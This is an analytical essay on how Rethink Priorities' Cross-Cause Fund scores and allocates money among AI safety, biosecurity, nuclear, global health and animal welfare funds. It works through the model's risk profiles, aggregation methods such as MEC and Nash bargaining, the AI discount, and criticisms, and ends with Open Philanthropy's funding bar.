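The first of those numbers is odd if the periods refer to when people live the years. At $4,100 per death averted, $1 million saves about 244 people, who can live at most 1,220 years in total over the next five years. The model evidently counts all of a saved child's remaining years in the period when the child would have died. For the catastrophe funds, it counts the value of each future year in that year. A worldview that gives less weight to later decades therefore reduces the value of an AI safety fund's benefits in 2070, but not the value of the years that a malaria charity's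 beneficiaries live then.

### What goes into the AI fund's row

The launch version counts only one kind of effect for catastrophe funds, the expected life-years saved by preventing catastrophes. Duffy described the calculation in the comments under the launch announcement. A project raises or lowers extinction risk for a while, which changes the probability that civilisation survives to each later year. The model multiplies the change for each year by the value of civilisation in that year, then adds up the results.

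For AI, the change in probability depends on how much of total extinction risk comes from AI, how much of that risk the fund's grants remove, and how likely the grants are to make things worse. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* calls the division of extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes "genuinely uncertain" and says that small changes to this division can move a large part of the money. It also calls the risk reduction from particular interventions an uncertain assumption.

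The shares of extinction risk must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for 60% of extinction risk and pandemics for 30%, and each fund removes the same fraction of its own risk per dollar. The AI fund then scores twice as high as the biosecurity fund. If ten percentage points move from pandemics to AI, the shares become 70% and 20%, and the AI fund scores 3.5 times as high.

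The chance that a fund backfires can affect which funds a donor would choose. Duffy said that a very risk-averse donor who puts even a 1% weight on the period after 500 years might avoid some of the catastrophe funds, because those funds have a high enough chance of raising existential risk to matter. A commenter in the same discussion said that people still argue about whether work on AI risk has done good or harm so far.

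The last big input is the future path of risk. Rethink Priorities largely assumes a time of perils, which in the earlier constant-value example made the same project worth 200 times as much as under constant risk. Duffy explained that this assumption keeps the sum over the far future manageable. It is also common among people who work on catastrophic risks, so she said using it represents their field in a way they would think fair. She also called the assumption a weakness, since risk might stay flat or rise and fall many times, and said that a later version could include other paths.

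That repair would have a limited effect on the comparison. If Rethink Priorities gave the time of perils a credence of only 10%, and the other paths contributed almost nothing, all three catastrophe funds would lose about nine tenths of their neutral score but stay in the same order. The AI fund would still score about 5 × 10²⁴ times as high as GiveWell.

### The published scores

The walkthrough gives these totals for the human-focused worldview under two risk profiles. They come from a dataset dated 31 March 2026, seven weeks before the last revision of the fund's launch allocation, so the allocation may be based on different numbers.

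| Fund | Neutral | Upside skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| LEAF | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Almost all of the AI fund's neutral score comes from the grid cell for life-years after year 500. Dividing that cell's value by the period's time factor of 0.10 gives 1.1 × 10³¹ life-years per $1 million. Effects before then could not visibly change the total, since even keeping all 8 billion people alive for an extra century would add less than 10¹² life-years.

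Sentinel Bio's cell holds about 10³² life-years. Even if $1 million removed all extinction risk, the future would need to contain at least that many life-years to produce this figure. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would supply only 10¹⁹, so the average must come from Rethink Priorities' simulations in which humanity spreads far beyond Earth.

Time factors do little to offset such large numbers unless they are zero. Under the neutral profile, the AI fund scores higher than GiveWell as long as the factor for the last period is above about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. A reader asked whether the model was very sensitive to whether that factor is zero, and Duffy agreed that it could be. She added that using several worldviews, some of which ignore the far future, reduces the effect on the fund's final allocation.

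In the March dataset, the AI fund scores a tenth as much as biosecurity or nuclear safety. A risk-neutral donor would only start giving to it once diminishing returns had cut the value of a further dollar to each of the other two by about 90%. This ranking is surprising because Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, which explains why the Cross-Cause Fund doesn't give everything to AI risk, concedes that a pure expected-value approach might suggest doing so. The fund's home page, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, warns that the split among catastrophe funds deserves less confidence than the rest of the allocation, because it depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much existential risk each area poses.

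### How the upside-skeptical profile works

The second column of scores comes from a rule that distrusts the most optimistic simulations. Rethink Priorities sorts a fund's simulated results from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Between there and the 99.9th percentile, a result at percentile p gets the weight

w(p) = exp(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (p − 97.5)).

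The weight is 0.22 at the 98th percentile, 0.05 at the 98.5th, 0.01 at the 99th and zero above the 99.9th. Rethink Priorities then divides the weights by their average, 0.978, so that they average 1. It chose a gradual decline because a sharp cut-off at, say, the 99th percentile would treat two almost identical results completely differently.

The rule lowers GiveWell's score by only 1%, because its best simulations aren't much better than its typical ones. LEAF's score falls by 9%. For a long shot, the rule removes nearly all of the benefit. If a project succeeds in a given fraction of simulations and all its successes are equally large, the share of the benefit that still counts (before dividing by the average weight) is as follows.

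| Project succeeds in | Share of its benefit that counts |
|---|---|
| 1% of simulations | 0.3% |
| 2% | 3.5% |
| 2.5% | 13% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 78% |

A project with a 5% chance of success keeps more than half its value, and one with a 1% chance keeps almost none. Rethink Priorities says that it chose the threshold where the decline starts by judgment, and that a different threshold would have produced different results.

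The rule also leaves harms unchanged, however unlikely they are. For example, the AI misalignment megaproject from the 2023 tool has a 2.7% chance of changing the risk at all. If every success counts as 1 unit, the tool's default inputs give an expected benefit of 0.0189, nearly eight times the expected harm of 0.0024, and a neutral score of 0.0165. The upside-skeptical profile reduces the benefit to 0.0005 but keeps the whole harm, so it rates the project as harmful, at about −0.002.

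A catastrophe fund can get a negative score even if its most likely outcome isn't harmful. In the megaproject example, the most likely outcome by a very wide margin is no effect, and the score is negative because it counts rare failures in full and rare successes hardly at all. Rethink Priorities instead explains the negative scores by saying that the model treats a catastrophe fund's most likely outcome as slightly harmful.

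A modeller who distrusts a simulation in which a trillion inhabited worlds are saved should presumably also distrust one in which the same number are lost, though someone might defend the asymmetry because charities and their supporters have more reason to exaggerate benefits than harms. Commenting on the launch announcement in a separate argument about insects and other soil animals, Michael St Jules described an alternative that discounts extreme gains and extreme losses symmetrically. The 2023 tool did something similar when it reported averages that excluded the most extreme results at both ends.

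### A small difference between two large numbers

The AI fund's negative score, which is 25 times the size of its neutral score, is much too large for this explanation alone. The megaproject's upside-skeptical score is about an eighth the size of its neutral score, with the sign reversed, and for biosecurity and nuclear safety the proportion is about a twentieth.

The two published columns are enough to work out roughly what is going on, though Rethink Priorities doesn't present this calculation itself. Multiplying an upside-skeptical score by the average weight of 0.978 gives the part of the expected value that the profile keeps. Subtracting that from the neutral score gives the part it removes, all of which comes from the best 2.5% of simulations. In units of 10³⁰:

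| Fund | Removed by the profile | Kept by the profile | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 11.7 | −0.5 | 11.2 |
| Longview nuclear fund | 11.6 | −0.5 | 11.1 |
| Longview AI fund | 27.6 | −26.5 | 1.1 |

The AI fund has the largest benefit in the best simulations, more than twice that of biosecurity. It also has a modelled harm of at least 26.5, which cancels 96% of that benefit. The harm may be larger, because the part that the profile keeps can include some benefits. If helping and harming changed the risk by equal amounts on average, a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming would give this result. Rarer but larger harms would also give it.

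The AI fund's neutral score is low because Rethink Priorities modelled AI safety work as having a very large effect that is roughly equally likely to be good or bad, not because it modelled the effect as small.

Small changes in the benefit or the harm therefore change the score a lot. If the benefit were 4% smaller, the score would be zero, and if it were 10% smaller, the score would be −1.7 × 10³⁰. The AI fund would score the same as biosecurity if the benefit were 37% larger or the harm 38% smaller. All of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty about the effect of AI safety grants.

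The AI fund's score probably depends less on AI's share of extinction risk, the input that Rethink Priorities singles out, than on the balance between help and harm. If a larger share increases the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, it can't change which is greater. For AI to catch up with biosecurity through its share alone, that share would have to be ten times as large, which is impossible if it is already more than a tenth.

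Risk aversion changes the score just as abruptly. The AI fund's score is negative under a worldview that weights harms just 5% more than benefits. The downside-critical profile, which weights harms five times as much as benefits, would take the score to about −10³² or lower.

The problem remains even if a donor ignores the far future. Under a worldview with the same time factors for the first hundred years and zero afterwards, preventing extinction is worth about 5.9 × 10¹¹ weighted life-years, assuming that extinction would otherwise happen immediately and that the population stays at 8 billion. To match GiveWell's 20,024 weighted life-years per $1 million, a catastrophe fund has to remove 0.034 microdooms per $1 million, or 0.01 percentage points of risk for about $3 billion. An AI safety fund that removed 0.01 percentage points at Linch's comfortable price of $100 million would easily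 beat GiveWell if it did no harm. If harm cancelled 96% of the benefit here too, the price would rise to $2.5 billion, and the fund would be only slightly better than GiveWell.

### How much could be simulation noise?

It is hard to estimate a mean by simulation when the mean is a small difference between two large numbers, because subtracting them doesn't shrink their random errors. The AI fund's neutral score might even be positive only by chance.

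As a simplified case, suppose the benefit comes from some number of equally large successes and the harm from about as many equally large failures, all drawn independently. The simulation then needs about 4,900 of each for the mean of 1.1 × 10³⁰ to be two standard errors above zero, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously. The successes all fall in the best 2.5% of results, so getting that many takes at least 190,000 runs.

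Real simulations of the far future are noisier than this, because a few runs with enormous futures make up most of the sum. If the AI fund's benefit and harm each depended on about 150 runs, as most of the megaproject's average did in the 2023 tool, the standard error would be about 3.1 × 10³⁰, nearly three times the mean. Even if the true mean equaled the published one, more than a third of repeat simulations would give a negative score.

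The 2026 model's scores may be less noisy than the 2023 tool's. Rethink Priorities now uses between thousands and millions of runs per fund, and a million would be enough to show whether a score is positive or negative, provided a few extreme runs didn't dominate the total. Duffy's description also suggests that the newer model calculates changes in the probability of survival directly, whereas the 2023 tool relied on catastrophes occurring in its simulations. But the value of the future still varies enormously between runs, so the totals may still depend on a few of them. Publishing a standard error next to each score would show whether its sign is reliable.

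The modelled harm in the upside-skeptical result comes from the inputs, since noise can't plausibly explain it. With the same 150 runs on each side, the standard error on the harm is about 2.2 × 10³⁰, so a harm of 26.5 × 10³⁰ is about twelve standard errors from zero.

Running the model more times doesn't improve its inputs, and a 4% error in the inputs matters as much as a 4% error from chance. A sensitivity analysis, which changes each input in turn to see how far the result moves, would help here. Duffy said in the launch discussion that one was coming, and Rethink Priorities still described it as in preparation in a later version of its FAQ. The same FAQ says that most inputs are single best guesses, whereas the methodology page says that long-run effects have a probability distribution for every input. The FAQ may be referring to inputs like moral weights, which have one fixed value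 in each worldview.

### What Rethink Priorities has changed since the launch

Rethink Priorities has since revised how a worldview turns the simulations into a score. As of November 2026, its methodology page describes two factors in place of the single time factor. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade, or for a future smaller than the estimates assume. The cluelessness factor reflects that a best guess about whether the long-run effects are good or bad may be arbitrary, in which case the worldview excludes those effects. Each factor ranges from 0 to 1 in each of the six periods. If the model multiplies them, a wash-out factor of 0.2 and a cluelessness factor of 0.5 reproduce the old time factor of 0.10.

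Cluelessness and upside scepticism both express doubt about the far future, but they affect the AI fund's score very differently. A cluelessness factor of zero removes both the far-future benefits and harms, so only the fund's effects on people in nearer periods count. Upside scepticism removes only the benefits and leaves a score of −2.71 × 10³¹. The published scores imply that Rethink Priorities is close to undecided about whether the AI fund does more good or harm, so cluelessness seems to describe that doubt better.

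The revised model also separates life-years saved from life-years "enabled", which are lived by people born later. This helps donors with a person-affecting view, on which an action is good only if it is good for particular people, and creating happy people doesn't count. In the launch version, such a donor had to lower the time factors, which also discounted long-run effects for other reasons, a fault Duffy had pointed out. Now the donor can give enabled life-years a weight of zero, which removes almost all of the AI fund's 10³¹ life-years without requiring any judgment about how predictable the future is.

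The model now separates distrust of extreme estimates from dislike of risk, which used to share one setting. A skeptical profile first sets how far to mark down the most extreme simulations, and a risk profile then sets how to turn the adjusted distribution into one score. A donor can therefore believe that the top estimates are inflated and still want to maximise expected value. Under the old arrangement, that donor might have had to pick the same column as someone who accepts the estimates but dislikes long shots.

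The 2026 model adds an uncertainty to animal welfare funds that makes them a little more like AI safety funds. Each worldview now includes a probability that an animal has moral status, meaning that its welfare matters at all, separate from how much it matters if it does. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain. Helping it is a gamble, whereas helping an animal that certainly suffers half as much as a human is not. The two have the same expected value, but under a risk-averse worldview the gamble scores lower, as does an AI grant that will probably have no effect.

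A remaining limitation, especially awkward for AI, is that the model lowers a fund's overall effectiveness as it receives more money without distinguishing whether further grants are less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire. When benefit and harm nearly cancel, this distinction can determine whether the score is positive or negative. If extra money bought 10% less benefit and 10% less harm, the AI fund's neutral score would fall by 10%, but if the harm stayed the same, the score would be negative. Rethink Priorities also notes that AI funders often try to influence policy in the same countries, so one bad intervention can make others less likely to succeed, and the model doesn't yet capture this.

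## How the Cross-Cause Fund turns conflicting scores into a split of money

For a donor who cares only about humans, Sentinel Bio has the highest score of any fund under the neutral risk profile and a negative score under the upside-skeptical one. When the Cross-Cause Fund launched in May 2026, it decided how to split its money using 14 worldviews and nine aggregation methods, which are rules for turning such conflicting scores into one allocation.

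### Fourteen worldviews and $2 million steps

Each worldview has a credence, and the 14 credences add up to 1. In the comments under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Laura Duffy said that five of the worldviews give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. She called these "clueless" worldviews, and together they have 30% of the credence. They rule out the scores of 10³⁰ and above but still allow giving to AI safety, because extinction in the next few decades would kill billions of people alive today.

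Another commenter objected that the default inputs put 60% of the credence on consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally. His own credence was much lower, and the model didn't include the theory he preferred. On its methodology page, Rethink Priorities describes the non-consequentialist worldviews as proxies. The model requires one number per fund, so these worldviews approximate what a duty-based theory might recommend without following its reasoning.

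The model allocates money in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the score of every fund that received money, using a separate diminishing-returns curve for each fund. Rethink Priorities based these curves on its own assessments and on input from outside experts and the fund managers.

Rethink Priorities' walkthrough shows the effect with larger steps of $10 million. A donor with $10 million and the neutral, human-focused worldview gives everything to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, the steps mostly alternate between the top two funds, giving Sentinel Bio $60 million and the nuclear fund $40 million. The AI fund's initial score is about a tenth of theirs, and it gets nothing. Sentinel Bio must therefore keep at least a tenth of its initial cost-effectiveness after receiving $50 million, because otherwise its last $10 million would have gone to the AI fund.

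The Cross-Cause Fund's recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million, divided into 100 steps of $2 million. The first round of payments was about a third of one step. Rethink Priorities defends applying the same percentages to small sums by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor's" total giving, which is large enough to use up the best opportunities.

That makes sense if donors will give about $200 million. If they give much less, the split sends money to funds that would only have received it later under the model. By the neutral worldview's scores, giving to nuclear safety early loses almost nothing, because its score is within 1% of biosecurity's. Giving to the AI fund early loses a lot, because an early dollar there does a tenth as much good as a dollar to biosecurity.

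### Splitting by credence or averaging the scores

The simplest aggregation method is credence-weighted splitting. The model divides the money in each step among the worldviews in proportion to their credences, then assigns each worldview's share to the fund that scores highest under that worldview.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) instead multiplies each worldview's score for a fund by the credence in that worldview, adds up the results, and gives the whole step to the fund with the highest total.

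The walkthrough compares the two methods for a donor with $10 million who has 20% credence in the neutral worldview and 80% in the upside-skeptical one. Credence-weighted splitting gives GiveWell $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. MEC gives Sentinel Bio all $10 million, because its average score is

0.2 × (1.12 × 10³¹) + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10²⁹) = 1.83 × 10³⁰,

compared with about 19,800 for GiveWell.

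According to the walkthrough, the 80% credence makes no practical difference here, since the skeptical worldview's scores are only around 10⁴. That is true of its score for GiveWell but not of its score for biosecurity, which is about −5 × 10²⁹. With a low enough credence in the neutral worldview, the average becomes negative. If that credence is p, biosecurity scores above zero only if

p × 11.2 > (1 − p) × 0.518,

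in units of 10³⁰, which requires p to be at least 4.4%. For the AI fund, the condition is

p × 1.10 > (1 − p) × 27.1,

which requires about 96%.

| Credence in the neutral worldview | Sentinel Bio | Nuclear fund | AI fund | First step under MEC goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.05 | −0.06 | −26.0 | GiveWell |
| 20% | 1.83 | 1.80 | −21.5 | Sentinel Bio |
| 50% | 5.34 | 5.29 | −13.0 | Sentinel Bio |
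| 97% | 10.85 | 10.75 | 0.25 | Sentinel Bio |

(Average scores in units of 10³⁰. GiveWell's is about 2 × 10⁴ throughout.)

A donor whose credence in the neutral worldview rises from 4% to 5% therefore moves the whole $10 million from GiveWell to biosecurity. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for cases where a view with a small credence controls a decision because it assigns such large values. The skeptical worldview can have the same effect in the opposite direction, since it assigns enormous negative values to the catastrophe funds.

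Even when the neutral worldview gets 97% credence, the AI fund receives no money until diminishing returns have reduced the scores of the other two catastrophe funds by about 98%. The remaining 3% of credence cancels three quarters of the AI fund's score.

The AI fund would do much better if the donor assigned the 80% to a clueless worldview, which leaves out both the benefits and the harms of the far future. The fund's average would then be about 2.2 × 10²⁹, far above GiveWell's but still below biosecurity's, and it would no longer be ruled out as harmful. Under MEC, whether doubt about the far future is modelled as cluelessness or as upside scepticism can therefore matter more than how much doubt there is.

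### Nash bargaining

Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods to MEC because they prevent one extreme worldview from taking the whole budget. Rethink Priorities asks readers to picture a "moral parliament", in which delegates for the different moral theories negotiate a fair split. In Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, the delegates choose the allocation that maximises

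(u₁ − d₁)^c₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^c₂ × …,

where uᵢ is the value of the allocation according to worldview i, dᵢ is the value of what happens if the talks fail, and cᵢ is the worldview's credence.

Nash bargaining can produce a compromise that both delegates prefer to splitting the money by credence. Suppose two delegates represent worldviews with equal credence and have $10 million to spend. One scores fund X at 10 points per $1 million and fund Y at 0, the other scores Y at 10 and X at 0, and both score fund Z at 8. Credence-weighted splitting gives X and Y $5 million each, which is worth 50 points to each delegate. Nash bargaining gives Z the full $10 million, which is worth 80 points to each. Multiplying all of one delegate's scores by a trillion would not change this result, but under MEC it would send all the money to that delegate's favourite fund.

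The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the walkthrough's case with 20% and 80% credence, if failure means that each delegate spends a share of the budget in proportion to its credence, no other allocation would be better for both, so the split stays at 20% for biosecurity and 80% for GiveWell. If failure means that nobody spends anything, the formula gives GiveWell practically all the money. The skeptical delegate thinks that even a few dollars for biosecurity would do more harm than GiveWell's whole grant could make up for, so it would rather have no deal than one that funds biosecurity.

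| Method | GiveWell | Sentinel Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted splitting | 80% | 20% |
| MEC | 0% | 100% |
| Nash bargaining, each delegate can spend their own share | 80% | 20% |
| Nash bargaining, no deal means no spending | almost 100% | almost 0% |

(The first two rows are published results. The last two apply the standard formula to the published scores.)

The AI fund can't win as a compromise here because both worldviews score it below biosecurity. A fund can benefit from bargaining if it is everybody's second choice, as fund Z was. The AI fund gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's seven example allocations. One of these divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews. A group with 40% of the credence values animals and sends $40 million to animal welfare funds, a neutral group with 45% divides its money between biosecurity and nuclear safety, and GiveWell gets the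 remaining $15 million. The Cross-Cause Fund's own 14 worldviews are more varied than these, so the examples don't show that its real allocation leaves AI out.

### Averaging the methods

Each method produces its own split of the $200 million. Rethink Priorities then gives each method a credence, separate from the credences in the worldviews, and averages the splits using the methods' credences as weights. It advises against putting more than half the credence on any single method. By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had cut the methods from nine to six. It had also commissioned a report on the subject from Harry Lloyd, a philosopher who specialises in moral uncertainty.

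Averaging limits the damage that any one method can do. If MEC has 10% of the credence, a fund that only MEC supports can get at most 10% of the budget. But the split still depends heavily on the credence given to each method. In the case with 20% and 80% credence, ignoring diminishing returns, moving ten percentage points of credence from credence-weighted splitting to MEC would move eight percentage points of the budget from GiveWell to biosecurity, or $16 million of a $200 million budget.

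The final average applies credence-weighted splitting to methods instead of worldviews. Someone who thinks MEC is the correct way to handle uncertainty would presumably want to use it for uncertainty about methods too, instead of accepting a compromise. Rethink Priorities has to settle on some final rule, and a weighted average is at least easy to understand and hard for any one method to dominate. But the fund's diversification comes partly from this choice, not only from the evidence about charities.

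### The recommended split and the first payments

One commenter said that animal welfare received 46% of the money at launch. Another complained that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that AI risk got about a third of the total, twice as much as public health. These figures imply roughly 46% for animal welfare, 18% for global health and 36% for catastrophic risks. The second commenter seems to have used "AI risk" for the whole catastrophe category, because otherwise nothing would be left for biosecurity and nuclear safety. The AI fund's own share must therefore have been smaller than 36%. Nick Laing, a critic of the fund, said that among the animal funds, the EA Animal Welfare Fund received 13%.

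The fund's home page shows the current split, which Rethink Priorities updates as its data and research change. The first distribution, of more than $700,000, followed the split Rethink Priorities recommended at the time. If that split was the same as at launch, about $320,000 went to animal welfare, $130,000 to global health and $250,000 to the three catastrophe funds combined.

Later payments may be delayed. Rethink Priorities tries to pass on donations within eight weeks if a recipient has good grants ready, but it holds some money back because the amount recommended for some funds could be several times their current budget.

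The commenter who cited the 2.5 ratio felt that animals shouldn't get more than people, but had no particular input in mind. Rethink Priorities' FAQ now gives three reasons for animals' large share. Animals that can plausibly suffer far outnumber humans, some interventions help many of them at low cost, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The last reason is especially relevant to AI safety, because a fund whose benefits depend on a long chain of assumptions scores lower under a risk-averse worldview.

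But the animal estimates also rely on guesswork. In a discussion of the first distribution, Vasco Grilo asked how Duffy had estimated the number of hens helped per dollar spent on cage-free campaigns. She had combined two estimates for The Humane League, which runs such campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal organisations, estimated 2 to 44 hens per dollar, with a best guess of 11. The Humane League reported 2 per dollar for its past work. Duffy multiplied that figure by 6 to 15 to credit the charity with speeding up later changes, then cut the result by 70% because further money probably does less good than past spending.

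The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar. Grilo pointed out that the outside estimate was also an average of past spending but had not received the same 70% cut. Applying the full cut to it would reduce the combined figure to about 5, although he thought the right cut was smaller. A twofold error is modest compared with the uncertainty about the AI fund, whose effect could even be negative.

### The discount for advanced AI

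The launch version of the model reduced the cost-effectiveness of every fund except the AI fund by 40%. The announcement described this as an allowance for a near-term AI catastrophe. Under a worldview in which such a catastrophe has a 40% probability, the other funds' scores fall by 40%. Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, said in the comments that the figure also covers the possibility that AI changes the world so much that current charities become pointless.

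When a commenter asked where the 40% came from, Davis said there was no rigorous model behind it. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgment. He hoped to replace the number with one from a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's.

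Another user found the setting baffling in Donor Compass, where it appeared as a slider for how much priority to give AI risk. A quick reader would take 0% to mean that AI risk doesn't matter, but it meant the tool made no adjustment to the other funds. The user also thought the model should already account for AI, and couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean.

Davis said the exact percentage makes little difference. Raising the discount to 90% doesn't send much more to AI, and it reduces the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear safety. He attributed this to how risk attitudes, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and aggregation interact.

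If the launch data were similar to the March scores, a more specific explanation is that worldviews that are neutral about risk and count the far future control only a small part of the budget. Under the neutral profile, a 90% discount reduces biosecurity's score from 1.12 × 10³¹ to 1.12 × 10³⁰, close to the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. The AI fund would then get about a third of the catastrophe money that the neutral worldview controls. Under the upside-skeptical profile, however, the AI fund's score is negative, while GiveWell's stays positive at any discount below 100%. The AI fund's share would therefore have risen a lot if the neutral, far-future worldviews controlled much of the budget.

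The discount's rough origin matters less than it first appears, because the AI fund's low share comes mostly from how the model scores the fund's harms and long shots. Making other charities look worse doesn't change those scores.

By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had replaced the blanket discount with a separate multiplier for each fund. A multiplier of 0.7 means that AI developments are expected to reduce a fund's cost-effectiveness by 30%, and a multiplier above 1 means they are expected to increase it, for example by making research faster. The multipliers exclude the possibility that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short, which the model now handles separately.

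In the launch discussion, Davis had given reasons for treating biosecurity differently. Some AI catastrophes might involve engineered pathogens, so stockpiles of protective equipment could remain useful in a world with very capable AI. The old discount couldn't account for this because it lowered biosecurity and nuclear safety by the same proportion. The new multipliers can change the order of the two causes, and a difference of 1% is enough to reverse it under the neutral profile.

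A multiplier still gives the same discount to a fund that will be 40% less effective and a fund that has a 40% chance of becoming useless. Davis thought the difference between the two mattered more than the exact size of the discount. Suppose a charity would save 100 lives in a world without advanced AI. A certain 40% loss and a 40% chance of saving no one both reduce its expected value to 60 lives. Duffy's 2023 report gives a formula for moderate risk aversion, with an exponent of 1.54. Under that formula, certainly saving 60 lives still scores 60, while the gamble scores 100 × 0.6^1.54, or about 46.

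### Criticisms of the fund and the replies

Laing's main concern was the makeup of the research team. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the team members' interests and earlier work, and concluded that half of them had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. He thought the team should have started with a wider range of opinions because it had so many subjective decisions to make.

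Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, including his own, which is why it publishes its assumptions. He also said that Laing had identified the wrong people. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis, who chose the aggregation methods, had once started a global health charity. Laing answered that he had searched Rethink Priorities' website for the cross-cause prioritisation team and found a page with photos and biographies. That page was for the Worldview Investigations team. Rethink Priorities now says that the project team comes mostly from that team and its Interdisciplinary Research team.

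Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants or payments for research from the organisations behind seven of the eight recipient funds, all except Sentinel Bio. It says it plays no part in these organisations' grant decisions. The ties cover all three causes, so they don't obviously favour one of them.

Davis asked critics to name specific inputs they considered wrong. He also argued that staff would find it hard to tilt the model even if they wanted to, because for many inputs nobody can predict how a change will affect the result. Animal moral weights are an exception, and anyone can inspect those. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of deliberate bias, but it makes his request harder to meet, because if staff can't tell which inputs matter, an outsider reading a spreadsheet can't either.

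Laing also found Rethink Priorities unreceptive to criticism in general. Davis apologised if it had seemed so and pointed to his reply about the AI discount, where he had admitted the number was shaky. The later change to separate multipliers and the revised treatment of the far future both support him.

Grilo wanted the model to include the effects of animal welfare campaigns on ants and termites in the soil, which he thinks could be larger than the effects on hens. Duffy declined because both the size and the direction of those effects are so uncertain. Grilo replied that the model gives weight to effects after 500 years, which are also very uncertain. Laing agreed that the two cases were alike but would have left out both.

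Duffy thought the two cases differed because researchers already have methods for estimating the long-run value of preventing extinction, and people at least agree that extinction would be bad, while nobody knows whether the campaigns help or hurt soil animals. She suggested that anyone still unconvinced should set the weights for everything after 100 years to zero.

Duffy's distinction holds for the value of preventing extinction but is much weaker for the AI fund. She added the condition that people can find interventions that reduce the risk. In the March scores, the modelled harm from the AI fund's grants cancels 96% of their benefit, so the direction of the fund's effect is almost as uncertain in the model as the direction of the effect on soil animals is to Duffy. By her own standard, one can fairly argue for leaving out the AI fund's far-future effects too, as is done under the clueless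 worldviews.

Rethink Priorities itself lists another weakness, which is that its method leaves out interactions between funders. The Cross-Cause Fund may pay for grants that another funder would have made anyway, or its grants may attract new funders to a field. Rethink Priorities says it has too little data on what funders would otherwise have done to model these effects, and that it chose recipient funds that stay in touch with others in their field, which should limit the problem.

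It expects the problem to be worse in fields with more money, where several funders might make the same grant. A simple adjustment would be to multiply a fund's effect by the share of its grants that nobody else would have made. If half of the AI fund's grants would have happened anyway, and the other funders leave the money they save unspent, both its benefit and its harm halve, which can't make a negative score positive. But if other funders are more likely to fund the good grants than the harmful ones, the benefit shrinks more than the harm. The two are so close that a 4% difference is enough to make the neutral score negative.

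### The promised sensitivity analysis

In the launch discussion, Duffy promised a sensitivity analysis, which would address several of these criticisms. In November 2026, the FAQ still had a note to check back for it.

In the same FAQ, Rethink Priorities says that sensitivity analyses show it which assumptions affect the allocation most. It may have done some of these analyses internally. It says that views about animals, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness estimates, and that small changes to the moral weight of invertebrates can substantially change the animal welfare share. It also warns that the catastrophe share can change greatly depending on the inputs chosen for far-future effects. It gives no figures for any of these effects.

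For AI safety, the most useful figures would show how the AI fund's share of the budget changes with the fund's chance of doing harm, and what its share is under each aggregation method separately. Donors can already try their own assumptions in Donor Compass, where the advanced mode lets them choose a method and combine several worldviews. One user said this mode was hard to use without a specialist background because it looked like a raw spreadsheet with unexplained terms such as "Lexicographic Maximin".

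## The bar at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving gives away far more money than the Cross-Cause Fund does. It first divides its budget between broad areas, such as global health and catastrophic risks, rather than scoring all its causes on one scale. Within an area, staff then ask whether a proposed grant does more good than the least effective work the same money would otherwise fund.

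### The last dollar

In January 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described this test in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If a foundation takes its best opportunities first, its last dollar does the least good. Every dollar it gives away today leaves one fewer for the end, so the cost of a grant is the good its last dollars would have done. A foundation that knew how much good that was could fund every opportunity that does more good per dollar each year and keep the rest of its money.

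In an invented example, suppose eight possible AI safety grants cost $100 million each and would remove 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.8 and 0.5 microdooms per $1 million. Funders with a total of $600 million can pay for the first six, so the bar is 1 microdoom per $1 million. The seventh grant would also reduce risk, but funding it would take money from a better one. If a funder with $200 million withdraws, the others can pay for only four grants and the bar doubles to 2, even though the grants themselves have not changed.

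The funder has to guess what it will be able to buy decades from now. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money, want to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes, so Cotra's team usually looked 50 to 100 years ahead. The guess is easier for global health because the funder can fall back on GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people. There are so many of them that GiveDirectly could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money with hardly any fall in returns. Its recipients are about 100 times poorer than the average American, so Cotra put the return at about 100 times the cost, which the last dollar spent on global health should at least match.

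### The global health bar

The actual bar is much higher, at 2,000 times the cost. Open Philanthropy values averting one DALY at $100,000 and, in 2025, aimed to fund health grants that avert one for about $50 or less. For grants that raise incomes, it values doubling one person's income for a year at $50,000. A 1% rise is worth about $500, so a grant meets the same bar if each $1 raises four people's incomes by 1% for a year.

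The bar also sets the most that Open Philanthropy will pay for a programme. Averting 10,000 DALYs is worth $1 billion in these units, so dividing by the bar of 2,000 gives a maximum price of $500,000.

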